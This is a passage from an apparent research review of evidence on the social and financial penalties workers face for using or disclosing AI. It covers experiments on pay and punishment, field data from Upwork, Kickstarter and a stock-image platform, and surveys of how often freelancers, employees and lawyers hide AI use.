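People also pay workers less for using AI. Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025, *People Reduce Workers' Compensation for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)*) ran 10 studies in which 3,346 participants consistently set lower pay for workers who had used AI tools. The project has since grown to 13 studies with 4,956 participants (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Penalty*). The cut appeared across different kinds of work and ways of paying, and in real payments to gig workers as well as hypothetical ones.

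Whether it is unfair to pay AI users less depends on what they are selling. Kim and colleagues found that people paid less partly because they thought AI users had put in less effort. An honest hourly bill is also smaller when AI shortens the work. A designer who charges by the hour can hardly object to being paid less for fewer hours, but one who sells a finished design has a better complaint, because the client gets the same design for less money.

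Participants also paid for agency, the researchers' term for how far the worker was the source of the main idea or creative contribution. Workers who kept creative control over the core of the task recovered most of the lost pay. This is compatible with Schilke and Reimann's finding that softer wording does not restore trust, because coming up with the concept is different from describing AI use more gently, and a client may pay nearly the full price while still trusting the worker a little less. Freelancers who mention AI while stressing their own control may therefore protect their pay, provided the claim is true.

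The pay penalty also shrank when the employment contract did not permit pay cuts. A fixed fee agreed before work starts should have a similar effect, at least until the client negotiates the next fee.

### Paying to punish

A client who cuts a fee saves money, so the cut may reflect thrift as much as disapproval. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) removed the financial motive by letting people punish AI users only if they paid to do so.

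A group of people in the UK first counted emojis in five pictures, for a bonus of 20p per correct answer. Some could press a button to see a correct answer from Google's Gemini model. Only people with five correct answers, and therefore a £1 bonus, went on to the next stage, so the AI users had scored the same as the others. Then 491 new participants each received 40p. They could keep it or spend some of it to destroy other people's bonuses. Every penny spent destroyed 5p, and nobody received the destroyed money.

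Participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus even when the person had no access to AI, which shows that some people do this for no obvious reason. They destroyed more as AI use increased. In one set of decisions they saw how often the person had actually pressed the button, and in another they saw only what the person had reported.

| Pictures counted with AI | Bonus destroyed, use observed | Bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
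|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants' penalties varied widely. Even when someone had used AI for every picture, at least half of the participants destroyed no more than 20% of the bonus, so a harsher minority accounts for much of the 36% average.

People who reported no AI use lost slightly more than people whose non-use was visible. Niszczota and Grützner attribute this to suspicion, since participants could not know whether the report was true. The gap is less than 2p of a £1 bonus, and people who claimed not to have used AI did not lose significantly more than those who never had access to it. Still, economic theory would predict a gap in this direction for a claim that nobody can prove. People who admitted using AI every time lost a little less than people whose use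 was observed.

Counting emojis is a poor proxy for professional work because it requires little besides effort. Someone who used AI for all five pictures skipped nearly everything the bonus was meant to reward, whereas a client who buys legal advice cares more about whether it is right than how much effort it took. The experiment also didn't let anyone stay silent about AI, though many freelancers do until a client asks. Because participants saw denials mixed in with admissions, they had more reason than an ordinary client to wonder who was lying.

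### Code review, where AI use is normal

Many software engineers now write code with AI, so they are a good group for testing whether the penalty survives once AI becomes routine. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those who were told this rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger when the author was a woman or an older worker, whereas Reif and colleagues had found no difference by age or gender.

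Researchers compare such results across studies using a measure called d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual ratings). The engineers' penalty was d = −0.31, or about a third of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 62% of the ratings for authors who didn't use AI would be above the average rating for authors who did.

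The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who did not use AI themselves. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of d = −0.46 among non-users and −0.02 among users. Only 41% of the engineers at that company, a large Chinese technology firm, had adopted AI. If both effects stayed the same while adoption rose to 98%, the overall penalty would shrink to about −0.03.

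Butler and colleagues tested a similar workforce at Microsoft. In October and November 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, two written with AI and two without. Of the engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code at least occasionally. They rated AI users' competence almost the same as non-users' (d = −0.07), a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one at the Chinese firm, provided the reviewers had noticed the statement about AI.

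Nobody checked whether the reviewers had noticed the statement that AI was used. It was a single sentence at the end of the note accompanying the code, much harder to spot than the author's job title, which appeared at the top of the page beside a name and photo. Reviewers did take in the title, since they rated identical code more harshly when it came from a junior engineer. Some clearly noticed the AI sentence too, because 28 of 238 written comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. But if half the reviewers missed it, a penalty as large as the Chinese one would appear half as large, and the results only narrowly rule that out.

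The result also calls for caution because every reviewer saw authors with and without AI, so some may have guessed the study's purpose and avoided looking biased. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, and engineers who sent their answers to a researcher at their own company may have hesitated to mark someone down for using them. Butler and colleagues did not register their plan in advance, and they present the result as a finding about one company where using AI is normal, not as a refutation of earlier work.

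### Will the penalty fade?

The code reviews suggest that the penalty fades as AI use becomes normal. *Inspired or entitled?* proposes that this happens because observers learn less about a person from their use of AI tools once those tools are standard. Other experiments are consistent with this. The hiring managers who often used AI preferred candidates who did too, and in the emoji experiment, regular AI users increased their punishment less as the other person used more AI.

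Schilke and Reimann's results fit less well. Trust fell even among participants who knew AI well and used it frequently, and a positive view of technology reduced the loss only slightly. But they asked a different question, and a manager may want to hire someone who is good with AI and still object to a professor who grades essays with it. Comparing users with non-users also can't prove that starting to use AI changes people's opinions of AI users, because those who already thought well of them may have adopted it first.

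Whether the judge is a client may matter less than how common AI is in the profession, though none of these experiments had clients and colleagues judge the same work. The patients and the designers' clients penalised AI use, while engineers who used AI hardly penalised their colleagues, which suggests that the penalty may persist wherever the judge is a client. The stronger reaction among younger people in the family-doctor experiment also counts against the idea that the penalty will disappear as younger clients replace older ones. But the Johns Hopkins clinicians were judging a fellow doctor, and they rated the skill of the one who relied on AI about 1.5 standard deviations lower, nearly five times the penalty at the Chinese firm. They answered in 2024, when a doctor who based decisions on generative AI was still unusual.

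Professionals who admit using AI may still be paid less even after clients stop thinking less of them for it. A client who uses AI every day may respect a lawyer no less for using it, but she also has a better idea of how little time a memo took and may ask for a lower fee on that basis, as KPMG did with its auditor.

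## Field evidence: what visible AI use costs in real markets

Most people in those experiments judged a stranger for a small payment and had no further dealings with them. Freelancers, artists and entrepreneurs have income at stake when buyers can see their AI use. They can also respond by using AI less, which ratings of strangers don't measure.

### Watching workers take advice from an AI

For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. The job paid $10 for about half an hour. In each of 50 rounds, workers sorted a blurred picture into one of 16 categories, such as cat or truck, and then saw an AI's answer. If the answers differed, workers could keep their own or switch to the AI's. Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time.

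The workers were also competing for a second job at twice the pay. Almog planned to offer it to 30% of them, guided by an HR specialist's scores. They all knew the specialist had been told to look for people who would be most accurate at the same AI-assisted task. A third knew the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while the rest knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

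| | AI use hidden from the specialist | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switches when the two answers differed | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's own 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose AI use was visible passed up about two more recommendations in 50 than workers whose use was hidden, and lost more than one correct answer as a result. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but the small difference in first-answer accuracy could be due to chance. They were also no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the hidden group's switches, that group's gain from the AI fell to almost exactly that of the visible group.

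Both groups would have done better by trusting the AI more. No worker was more accurate than the AI when working alone, and someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored about 85%.

### The penalty they expected

Almog describes the workers' choice with a simple rule. Let p be the worker's confidence in her own answer, κ the chance that the AI is right, and λ the penalty she expects for relying on it, measured in accuracy. She gets the best score by switching when

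p < κ − λ.

If nobody can see her AI use, λ is zero and she should switch whenever she is less than 85% sure of her answer.

Almog asked 93 of the workers who returned for the second job to act as evaluators, to see whether they would impose such a penalty too. Each scored 20 real profiles showing other workers' accuracy and AI reliance, and earned more if the worker they were matched with did well. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and an extra percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. On a 50-image job, three more switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered a profile's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Of the 70 evaluators with a statistically clear reaction to AI reliance, 69 penalised it.

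Under the rule, with a penalty of 0.36, a worker should switch to the AI's answer only if she is less than 49% sure her own is right. She should keep an answer she thinks has a 60% chance of being right, even though the AI's has an 85% chance. Avoiding the AI was therefore a sensible response to evaluators like these. The evaluators' behaviour is harder to justify, because they were paid based on how accurate someone would be with the AI's help, which final accuracy already measured.

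Almog also wanted to know what workers feared their AI use would reveal about them. If he had asked directly, they might have given answers that sounded good, so he used Upwork's public feedback, which future employers can read. Each worker chose one sentence for their feedback that praised their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. Those in the visible groups learned that the feedback would also show whether they had relied on AI more than average. The choice mattered to their careers, so they had reason to pick the sentence that would best counter the impression they feared their AI use would give.

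In the visible groups, 25.8% of workers chose confidence in their judgment, compared with 11.9% in the hidden group. Effort remained the most popular choice in both. Workers apparently feared looking unable to think for themselves if they followed the AI, more than they feared looking lazy. But Almog had told the visible groups that heavy AI reliance might worry employers, so the method can show which fear workers had in mind but not how many would have worried without the hint.

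Northwestern's ethics committee thought the feedback might harm workers, so Almog let them object to having their AI reliance published. About 30% objected, and he left AI reliance out for everyone. Those who objected actually chose to withhold information about their AI use from future employers, rather than just saying they would.

To reassure them, half of the workers with visible AI use were also told that the specialist knew about their strong record on Upwork, but they avoided the AI just as much as the others. Workers often explained that their record raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. This result does not support Reif's suggestion that the penalty may be weaker for someone already known for hard work, though a sentence in the instructions is a poor substitute for years of working together.

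Workers might also avoid AI because they don't want to show an employer that it could replace them. Almog (2026), in a later version of *Barriers to AI Adoption*, says he fixed the share of second-job offers at 30% partly to reduce this fear. Using the AI could then affect who got the work, but not how much work there was.

### Kickstarter's disclosure rule

Upwork workers could give up the AI for a few images and lose little. On Kickstarter, where people fund creative projects in advance, many creators had used AI before anyone asked about it. Since 29 August 2023, the site has required creators to disclose whether and how they used AI, and it publishes their answers on the project page. It can suspend projects that don't disclose AI use and ban creators who misrepresent it.

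In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) studied 35,832 projects that ended within about a year of the change. They estimate that the rule reduced the funds raised by AI-involved projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%.

The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose a typical AI project raised $10,000 before the rule and $4,800 after it, while other projects went from $8,000 to $6,400. The other projects lost 20%, so without the rule AI projects should have fallen to about $8,000. They raised $4,800, 40% less than that. The comparison removes the effect of anything that changed all projects equally, such as a weaker economy. It assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, and in the year before the rule they roughly did.

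Wang and Liang calculated the 39.8% using logarithms, so a small project that loses half its funding counts as much as a large one that loses half. The figure therefore does not mean that total funding fell by 40%. Kickstarter pays out only if a project reaches its goal, and the share of AI projects that did so fell by 5.7 percentage points relative to other projects.

A bigger problem is that the study identified AI projects by searching titles and descriptions for 132 terms, such as "neural network" and "ChatGPT". About 5,300 projects matched. These would include gadgets advertised as AI-powered, whose backers knew about the AI without any disclosure rule. Only 1,220 projects in the whole sample disclosed AI use. If the matching projects were spread over time like the rest, about 3,000 of them ended after the rule, and about 60% of those disclosed no AI use.

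Wang and Liang therefore ran a second comparison, limited to projects that disclosed AI use and similar projects that didn't, with matched projects from before the rule for each group. Funds fell by 63% and backers by 47%. A larger drop makes sense if disclosure was the cause, because every project in the first group had disclosed. But the matched projects from before the rule may not have used AI at all. If AI later made campaigns easier to launch, the disclosing group would include more weak projects, which would have raised less money under any rule. Creators with the most to lose may also have hidden their AI use, leaving weaker projects among those that disclosed.

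The timing raises another doubt, because the rule came nine months after the release of ChatGPT and backers may have tired of AI that year. AI projects raised about 25% more than comparable projects before the rule and about 25% less afterwards. The direction of the result is believable, since it agrees with the rating experiments, but 40% is probably a poor estimate of how much funding a creator loses by disclosing AI use.

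### How creators worded it

Wang and Liang had a language model score the disclosures on several qualities. Other things being equal, projects with detailed disclosures raised about twice as much as those with vague ones. Projects whose disclosures read as personal and honest had a similar advantage over those whose disclosures did not, but neither quality eliminated the loss. Projects with very enthusiastic disclosures raised about 40% less, and projects in which AI did most of the creative work raised less than half as much as those in which it only assisted.

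A creator who writes a clear and honest note about AI may also run a better campaign in other ways, so Wang and Liang tested the effect of the note itself by altering real disclosures and showing them to 318 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to pledge averaged 4.8 for a detailed version and 3.2 for a vague one. An authentic tone raised it from 2.7 to 4.3, while an overexcited tone lowered it from 4.6 to 3.2. The overexcited tone made people suspect AI washing, which lowered their opinion of the creator's competence. Each version had only about 40 readers, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

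In Prajod's study, by contrast, detailed disclosure lowered readers' trust in news articles. Kickstarter backers may value detail more because they have to decide whether the creator can deliver a product that doesn't exist yet. A vague mention of AI leaves them guessing how much of the work the creator can do.

### Labelled images that sold

Buyers were much more receptive to AI on a large stock-image platform, where businesses and journalists license pictures. In December 2022, the platform began allowing AI-generated images if artists label them, and it suspends artists who lie about it. It still banned AI images of real brands for legal reasons, so Goldberg and Lam (2025) used brand searches as the comparison group in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. They estimate that allowing AI increased total image sales by 39%, although sales of images made without AI fell and the number of artists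 working without it dropped by 23%.

Newer estimates are larger. According to the Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Goldberg, total sales rose 82% while sales of images made without AI fell 28%.

Every AI image was supposed to carry a label, so the study cannot show how many more would have sold without one. It does show that many buyers will choose work they know is AI-made. These buyers could see the whole image before using it, so they didn't need to trust the artist's competence. The platform also charged the same for every image, so a buyer who saw the label couldn't ask for a discount.

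### Freelancers' fees

Most freelancers negotiate their prices. In *The Dual Impact of AI Use Disclosure*, Hwang and Yang (2025) collected profiles and work records from 2024 on Upwork and Behance, a portfolio site for creative professionals. Creative freelancers who declared AI use earned less per project and per hour than those who didn't mention it. Non-creative freelancers who declared it earned more.

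These differences may have little to do with disclosure. The creative freelancers who declared AI use had fewer followers. The gap in project prices remained after adjusting for this, but they may have been less established in other ways. The few who offered services both with and without AI charged about the same for each. Non-creative freelancers who list AI skills may include engineers who build AI systems, and their fees can't be used to predict what an accountant would earn after admitting to using ChatGPT.

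Clients can also demand a discount without knowing whether a freelancer uses AI. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. One marketer said that clients justified lower offers by telling her, "I can do this with AI, too." A former designer said that the informal five-dollar minimum for a logo had collapsed and that some people now charge one dollar. He blamed inexperienced competitors first, then design templates and AI.

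Only three of the 30 interviewees described price pressure directly, so the interviews don't show how common it is. But like KPMG's demand to its auditor, they suggest that staying silent about AI use protects a fee only while the client thinks the work is hard. A good reputation may also do less to protect a fee. In an analysis of Upwork data reported by the UCLA Anderson Review, Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang found that clients put less value on strong credentials and reputations in fields where AI can do much of the work.

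### What carries over to law, consulting and medicine

A client who orders a legal memo is more like a Kickstarter backer than a buyer of stock images. She agrees to pay before she can see the work and may not be able to judge it afterwards, so she relies more on her opinion of the lawyer. If she learns that AI wrote most of the memo, she may doubt the lawyer's competence, as backers doubted creators who relied heavily on AI.

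The people in these markets rarely had long relationships, unlike many professionals and their clients. A Kickstarter backer may know nothing about a creator beyond the project page, so the losses may be larger than a professional would face with an established client.

Professional duties also raise the stakes of avoiding AI to look better. An Upwork worker who ignored good advice risked a $20 job, while a radiologist who rejects a correct AI finding because her supervisor tracks how often she agrees with the AI could harm a patient. Unlike the Upwork workers, she also has a legal reason to follow the AI, since jurors may side with the patient if she overrules a correct finding.

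An evaluator could see how often Almog's workers followed the AI, so they could avoid the penalty only by using it less. In most professional work nobody keeps that count, so a lawyer who fears the same penalty can keep using AI and say nothing, as many freelancers do. Whether people respond to this fear by using less AI or by hiding their use can therefore depend on whether their employer tracks it.

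Organisations can also lose people by disclosing their own AI use. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, in which participation was about a quarter lower when they learned that AI would match them with employers. Participation was lower whether the comparison group expected a human to do the matching or had no information about it.

Hiding AI use causes problems too. Employers have long used written applications to judge how able and interested a freelancer is, which is harder when AI can write them. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) uses data from the platform Freelancer.com to simulate hiring when applications no longer help employers tell workers apart. In the simulation, employers hire the most able workers 19% less often and the least able 14% more often.

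A firm that makes AI use visible therefore has to consider who sees it and what they can do with that information. Almog suggests making individual choices less visible, which would probably make workers more willing to use a helpful tool but could also keep clients from learning how AI was used. A consulting firm could avoid some of this conflict by telling clients what AI did in a project without ranking its analysts by how often they used it.

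## Surveys of workers, freelancers, lawyers and clients

Almog could measure AI use directly because he designed the task. To study ordinary professional work, researchers usually have to ask people whether they use AI and whom they tell. But someone who hides AI use from a client may also hide it from a researcher, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### What freelancers assume and clients expect

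The best-documented of these surveys is by Hwang and colleagues, who asked freelancers and clients similar questions and published their questionnaires. They interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed another 100. They then surveyed 145 clients and showed those clients' AI policies to 100 more freelancers. They recruited all the participants through freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, from fields including IT, marketing, accounting and healthcare.

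Most of the freelancers (78.8%) used AI in their work. Only 8.6% would tell a client about it before the client asked, while 25.9% of clients expected them to. The 8.6% is about eight people, so the true share among similar freelancers could plausibly be from 4% to 16%. Still, the gap between freelancers and clients was larger than chance would usually produce.

Hwang and colleagues also report that 53.8% of freelancers considered disclosure unnecessary, compared with 40.7% of clients, but the two groups had different answers to choose from. Clients could say that they didn't mind whether freelancers disclosed AI use. The nearest answer on the freelancers' form was "No, I would not disclose at all", listed beside the option of disclosing if asked. If the 53.8% chose that answer, more than half of the freelancers would stay silent even when a client asked, which is much worse than considering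 disclosure unnecessary. In the interviews, however, only three of the 41 freelancers said they would never disclose, while 16 would tell a client who asked. Many of those who ticked "not at all" therefore probably meant that they saw no need to mention AI, and might well answer a direct question honestly.

Part of the gap comes from freelancers overestimating how well clients can spot AI use. While 63.5% of freelancers thought clients could spot it most of the time, clients rated their own ability at 3.11 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant about half the time. Clients may also be overestimating their ability, because they don't find out when they miss AI use. The platforms offered no tool for detecting it.

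Freelancers also took a large order with a short deadline and low pay as a sign that the client expected them to use AI. One interviewee considered a request for 500 spreadsheet tasks by the following Wednesday "a clear green light".

Freelancers who thought clients would allow AI were often right. About 78% of clients permitted it, and 39% wanted freelancers to use it as much as possible, while 14% discouraged it entirely. About 66% of freelancers thought they were allowed to use AI, though the gap with clients' answers could be due to chance. Some freelancers may have kept quiet about AI use that their clients would have accepted. But a client who permits AI may still want to know when a freelancer uses it, for example to decide how carefully to check the result.

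Written policies did not close the gap. Some clients told freelancers to use AI with "common sense" or to avoid it on "sensitive topics", without saying which topics those were. Some policies that banned AI still allowed it for drafting or administrative work. Clients and freelancers also disagreed about generating ideas, as they did about emails. The clients all considered it a major task, but many freelancers considered it minor if AI only helped with early brainstorming.

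Freelancers thought these policies allowed more than they did when they were strict, and less when they were permissive. When a policy allowed AI for some tasks, about half of the freelancers thought they would have to disclose using it, though most clients saw no need. When a policy banned AI, clients were more likely than freelancers to think its use should be disclosed, so freelancers who followed their own reading of the rules would have kept quiet with some clients who needed to know.

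Freelancers who had worked under a written AI policy before understood new ones better, so some of the confusion may fade with experience. Policies in real use may also be less vague than those in the study. Clients who had no policy wrote one while filling out the questionnaire, so some of the policies had never governed any work.

### Employees who avoid revealing AI use

The most widely quoted figure on hidden AI use among employees comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which reports that 57% have used AI in "non-transparent ways". Researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). But the findings about work come from about 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

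According to a headline also listed on that page, over half of workers hide their AI use from their bosses. The survey questions were about how often people had "avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" and how often they had "presented AI-generated content as your own". Neither question mentioned bosses, so someone who reported doing either may have been thinking of a client or a colleague.

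The 57% also includes people who answered "rarely", so an employee who once sent an AI-written email without mentioning it counts the same as one who hides AI use every day. On each of the two questions, about 40% said they had done it sometimes or more often, and another 16% to 19% said rarely.

The 57% figure looks more like an average of the two questions than the share of people who had done at least one of the two things. It can't be that share, because 61% said on one question alone that they had done it at least rarely. The figure also seems to cover only employees who use AI at work. Since 27% of all employees never use it intentionally at work, a fairer figure for the whole workforce would be about 42%.

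Many of these employees may have had no clear rule to follow. Only two in five said their employer had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed. Someone unsure of the rules has a reason not to ask, because the answer might be no. One freelancer similarly told Hwang and colleagues that it was better to ask for forgiveness than permission.

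A survey by WalkMe, which makes software that helps employees use other software, suggests that this behaviour is becoming less common. The share of workers who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit*). The 2026 survey covered 2,037 working adults in the United States, so the drop of 16 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, provided the two surveys asked similar people the same question.

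This does not show that workers disclose more. "Passing off" implies dishonesty, and as AI becomes ordinary, fewer people may think the phrase describes sending a report that Claude drafted. WalkMe's own explanation is that workers "are becoming more comfortable". A worker who didn't tell her manager about her AI use in either year could have answered yes in 2025 and no in 2026.

WalkMe also found AI washing among employees. In 2026, 28.3% admitted they had pretended in a meeting to know about AI, down from 45.2% the year before. Among the youngest workers, 45% had pretended to be more skilled with AI than they were, compared with 13% of baby boomers. The same person could exaggerate their AI skills and also hide their use of AI.

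### Not mentioning, hiding and claiming credit

Suppose an analyst has ChatGPT draft a memo, rewrites half of it and sends it to her manager without mentioning AI. If she also deletes a leftover line in which the chatbot offers to shorten the text, so that her manager won't suspect anything, she has hidden her use of AI. If he praises her writing and she says she spent the whole weekend on it, she has lied.

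She would probably say yes when asked whether she "avoided revealing" AI use if she had deleted the line, but might say no if she had only sent the memo. She might say yes in all three cases when asked whether she "presented AI-generated content as her own", because her name was on the memo, or no in all three, because she had rewritten so much of it. The wording of the questions doesn't determine which answer is right.

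| Survey | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Freelancers | They would tell clients before being asked | 8.6% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees who use AI | They had avoided revealing AI use or presented its content as their own, at least rarely | 57% |
| Lichtenberg, on WalkMe | Working US adults | They had passed off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5% |

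Many freelancers would tell a client who asked about their AI use, and some clients don't want to know, so the first row does not show that over 90% of freelancers conceal it. The 57% comes closer to measuring concealment because "avoided revealing" suggests intent, but the question doesn't cover whether anyone wanted the information. The WalkMe question probably misses most people who simply say nothing, although they may be the largest group.

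### The reasons people give

The freelancers who spoke to Hwang and colleagues mostly considered silence a small risk. They knew that a client who objected to AI could cancel the contract or demand a refund, and most said they would accept either outcome. But they thought such clients were rare, and none described a direct conflict with a client over AI. In the terms of the silence condition, they believed q, the chance of exposure to a client who minded, was low. They also expected to fall behind cheaper and faster competitors if they didn't use AI. The few who never disclosed AI use gave more defensive reasons, such as fear that clients would undervalue their work or not hire them again.

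In a 2025 survey by the software company Ivanti, some workers said they hid their AI use because they wanted a secret advantage. An employee who finishes a report in half the time looks unusually able only as long as her colleagues don't know how she did it. This motive should weaken as others adopt the same tools. The ratchet effect, in which employers raise targets once they see that workers can produce more, gives her another reason to keep quiet, even when everybody uses AI.

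Professionals mentioned the stigma of using AI in interviews with Anthropic, the company behind Claude, in late 2025. Stigma also appears in the answers reported in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026). Wei, Subbiah and colleagues asked people to describe one AI-assisted task that felt like their own work and one that did not, and to say whether they would tell others about the AI. Some respondents were proud of the work but reluctant to disclose how they had done it. They worried that a simple "made with AI" label would erase their own contribution, and preferred to explain what they and the AI had each done.

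Others adapted to their audience. Some would tell colleagues but not clients, while one lecturer would not tell colleagues who were enthusiastic about AI that an experiment with it had failed. What people hide therefore depends on what those around them admire. In an office full of AI enthusiasts, an employee may be more embarrassed to admit writing a report without AI than with it.

These answers help identify motives but not how common each one is. Only 64 people described at least one task, and Wei and colleagues recruited them largely through their own networks, which favoured highly educated, heavy AI users. People may also prefer to give reasons that reflect well on them. A freelancer can comfortably tell an interviewer that mentioning AI feels awkward, but a lawyer is much less likely to say that she keeps quiet about it to bill for hours she didn't work.

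### Corporate clients in the dark

In the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), 67% of corporate legal departments said they didn't know whether their outside law firms use AI, and 60% of corporate tax departments said the same about their outside tax firms. Most of the remaining legal departments said their firms did use it. The survey covered 1,514 professionals in 27 countries in October and November 2025.

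The sample came from lists supplied by Thomson Reuters and included only people familiar with AI. In-house lawyers who know little about AI are probably even less likely to know what their outside firms do with it, so the true share may be higher than 67%. But a respondent may have answered "don't know" even though the firm disclosed its use of AI, because the firm told someone else in the department or mentioned AI in an engagement letter that the respondent never read.

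Clients who ask a firm whether it uses AI don't always get a clear answer. The managing director of a UK corporate tax department described the usual reply as "Yes, no, well sometimes... we don't know". A firm that has no record of which staff use AI can't give clients a reliable answer, even if it tries to be honest. About 41% of law firms and 37% of tax firms had some clients who told them to use AI and others who told them not to. Fewer than one in five corporate departments required its use through guidelines or tenders.

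About three quarters of both law firms and legal departments thought the firm should start the conversation about AI, yet two thirds of clients still don't know whether their firms use it. One explanation is that discussing AI soon leads to discussing fees. *The great AI disconnect* (Warren, 2026) quotes a chief legal officer who suspected that firms would save time with AI but still bill for the hours the work used to take: "It's dishonest, but so are many firms." Another in-house lawyer had noticed that bills hadn't changed, and concluded that the firms were either using AI inefficiently or doing the work twice. Both lawyers would have been just as suspicious of an honest firm that said nothing about AI.

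### Why 81% of firms and 7% of clients can both be right

Clio surveyed 513 legal professionals and 500 members of the public in the UK and Ireland for a report published in 2026. The share of lawyers using AI is reported as 89%, or as 88% in Clio's *The 2026 Legal Insights Report* (2026). Clio's *Legal AI Use Is Widespread in UK&I, But Integration Challenges Remain* (2026) reports that 81% of firms said they disclosed AI use to clients "at least occasionally", while 7% of clients recalled their lawyer telling them, unprompted, that AI was involved in their case. The 7% is sometimes misquoted as the share of lawyers who tell their clients they use AI.

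According to Joshua Lenon, Clio's lawyer in residence, another 10% of clients learned about the AI only when they asked, and the remaining 83% either didn't know whether their lawyer had used AI or believed that the lawyer hadn't. So about 17% of clients knew about AI in their case because a lawyer had told them.

The firms' claim is compatible with this because a firm that tells only a few clients still discloses "at least occasionally". If 81% of firms each told 9% of their clients, and all firms had the same number of clients, about 7% of all clients would have heard about AI from their lawyer. A firm that discloses AI use only in its largest cases could truthfully be among the 81% even if it tells most of its clients nothing.

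Timing probably explains part of the gap too. Clio reports that 70% of the legal professionals had started using AI within the past year. Someone who last hired a solicitor in 2022 would remember no disclosure, most likely because the solicitor wasn't using AI. Clio's announcement doesn't give the number of people behind the 7% or the dates when they hired a lawyer. The survey also didn't match lawyers with their own clients, so it can't show how many clients a firm told or how many of those clients forgot.

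Lenon's own explanation is that firms do disclose AI use, but clients don't take it in because they care about what the lawyer will do and what it will cost. They treat a notice about AI like the fine print of a user agreement. He recommends putting a clear statement in the client care letter, which solicitors send at the start of a case. That would help clients who read the letter, but the letter is also where fine print usually goes. A sentence in the email that delivers an AI-assisted document would be harder to miss.

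Finally, some firms may have exaggerated. Lawyers who know that clients value openness have a reason to say that their firm discloses AI use, and they can say it does so "occasionally" after a single case. The figure was similar in Australia, where 84% of firms said they disclosed AI use to clients, according to Clio's *2026 Australian Legal Insights Report* (2026). This shows that such claims are common, but it is not further evidence that firms told their clients.

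The clients' answers are therefore better evidence of what clients know, and the firms' answers are weak evidence of how often lawyers bring up their AI use. Among the public, 79% thought lawyers should disclose AI use, but only 10% of clients recalled finding out by asking. If most lawyers and clients wait for the other side to raise the subject, it may never come up, even when neither side wants to avoid it.

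### Asking about a friend instead

Surveys can count hidden AI use only if respondents admit to it, and people tend to under-report what they think others will judge badly. The University of Melbourne and KPMG warn that this tendency, called social desirability bias, may have made their own figures too low, even though their survey was anonymous.

Indirect questioning is one way to test for this bias. Researchers ask people about their own behaviour and that of their peers, on the theory that people have nothing to lose by being honest about others. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas did this with 338 university students in *Underreporting of AI use* (2024). About 60% of the students said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did.

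The gap of 30 percentage points could mean that students hid their own use of AI, exaggerated that of others, or both, as KQED notes. If they were right about their peers, 90% used AI and a third of the users denied it. If they were honest about themselves, 60% used it and they overestimated their peers' use. The true figure may lie in between. If it was 75%, one user in five denied using AI and students overestimated their peers' use by 15 points.

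Ling, Kale and Imas therefore asked students to explain the gap, and concluded from their answers that social desirability bias was a key cause. Kale told The Hechinger Report that students don't want their peers to think them dishonest or unable to do the work. The students' explanations support the idea that some students lied, but they can't show how many, because a student can believe that others are ashamed of using AI and still overestimate how many use it.

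The wording may also have widened the gap. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas explains that students answered the same questions about themselves and about "a representative friend". If 60% of students use AI, a typical student uses it, so every student could correctly say that a representative friend does. The figure for friends would then be 100%, even if nobody lied or misjudged their friends. Imas and his colleagues also asked how many days a week each person used AI, and this problem would affect that comparison less.

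In the Melbourne survey, similarly, 47% of employees said they had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 63% said they had seen or heard of others doing so. This difference is weak evidence of under-reporting because many people can know about the same colleague. If one accountant in an office of twenty pastes client data into ChatGPT and everybody hears about it, the other nineteen can all report it.

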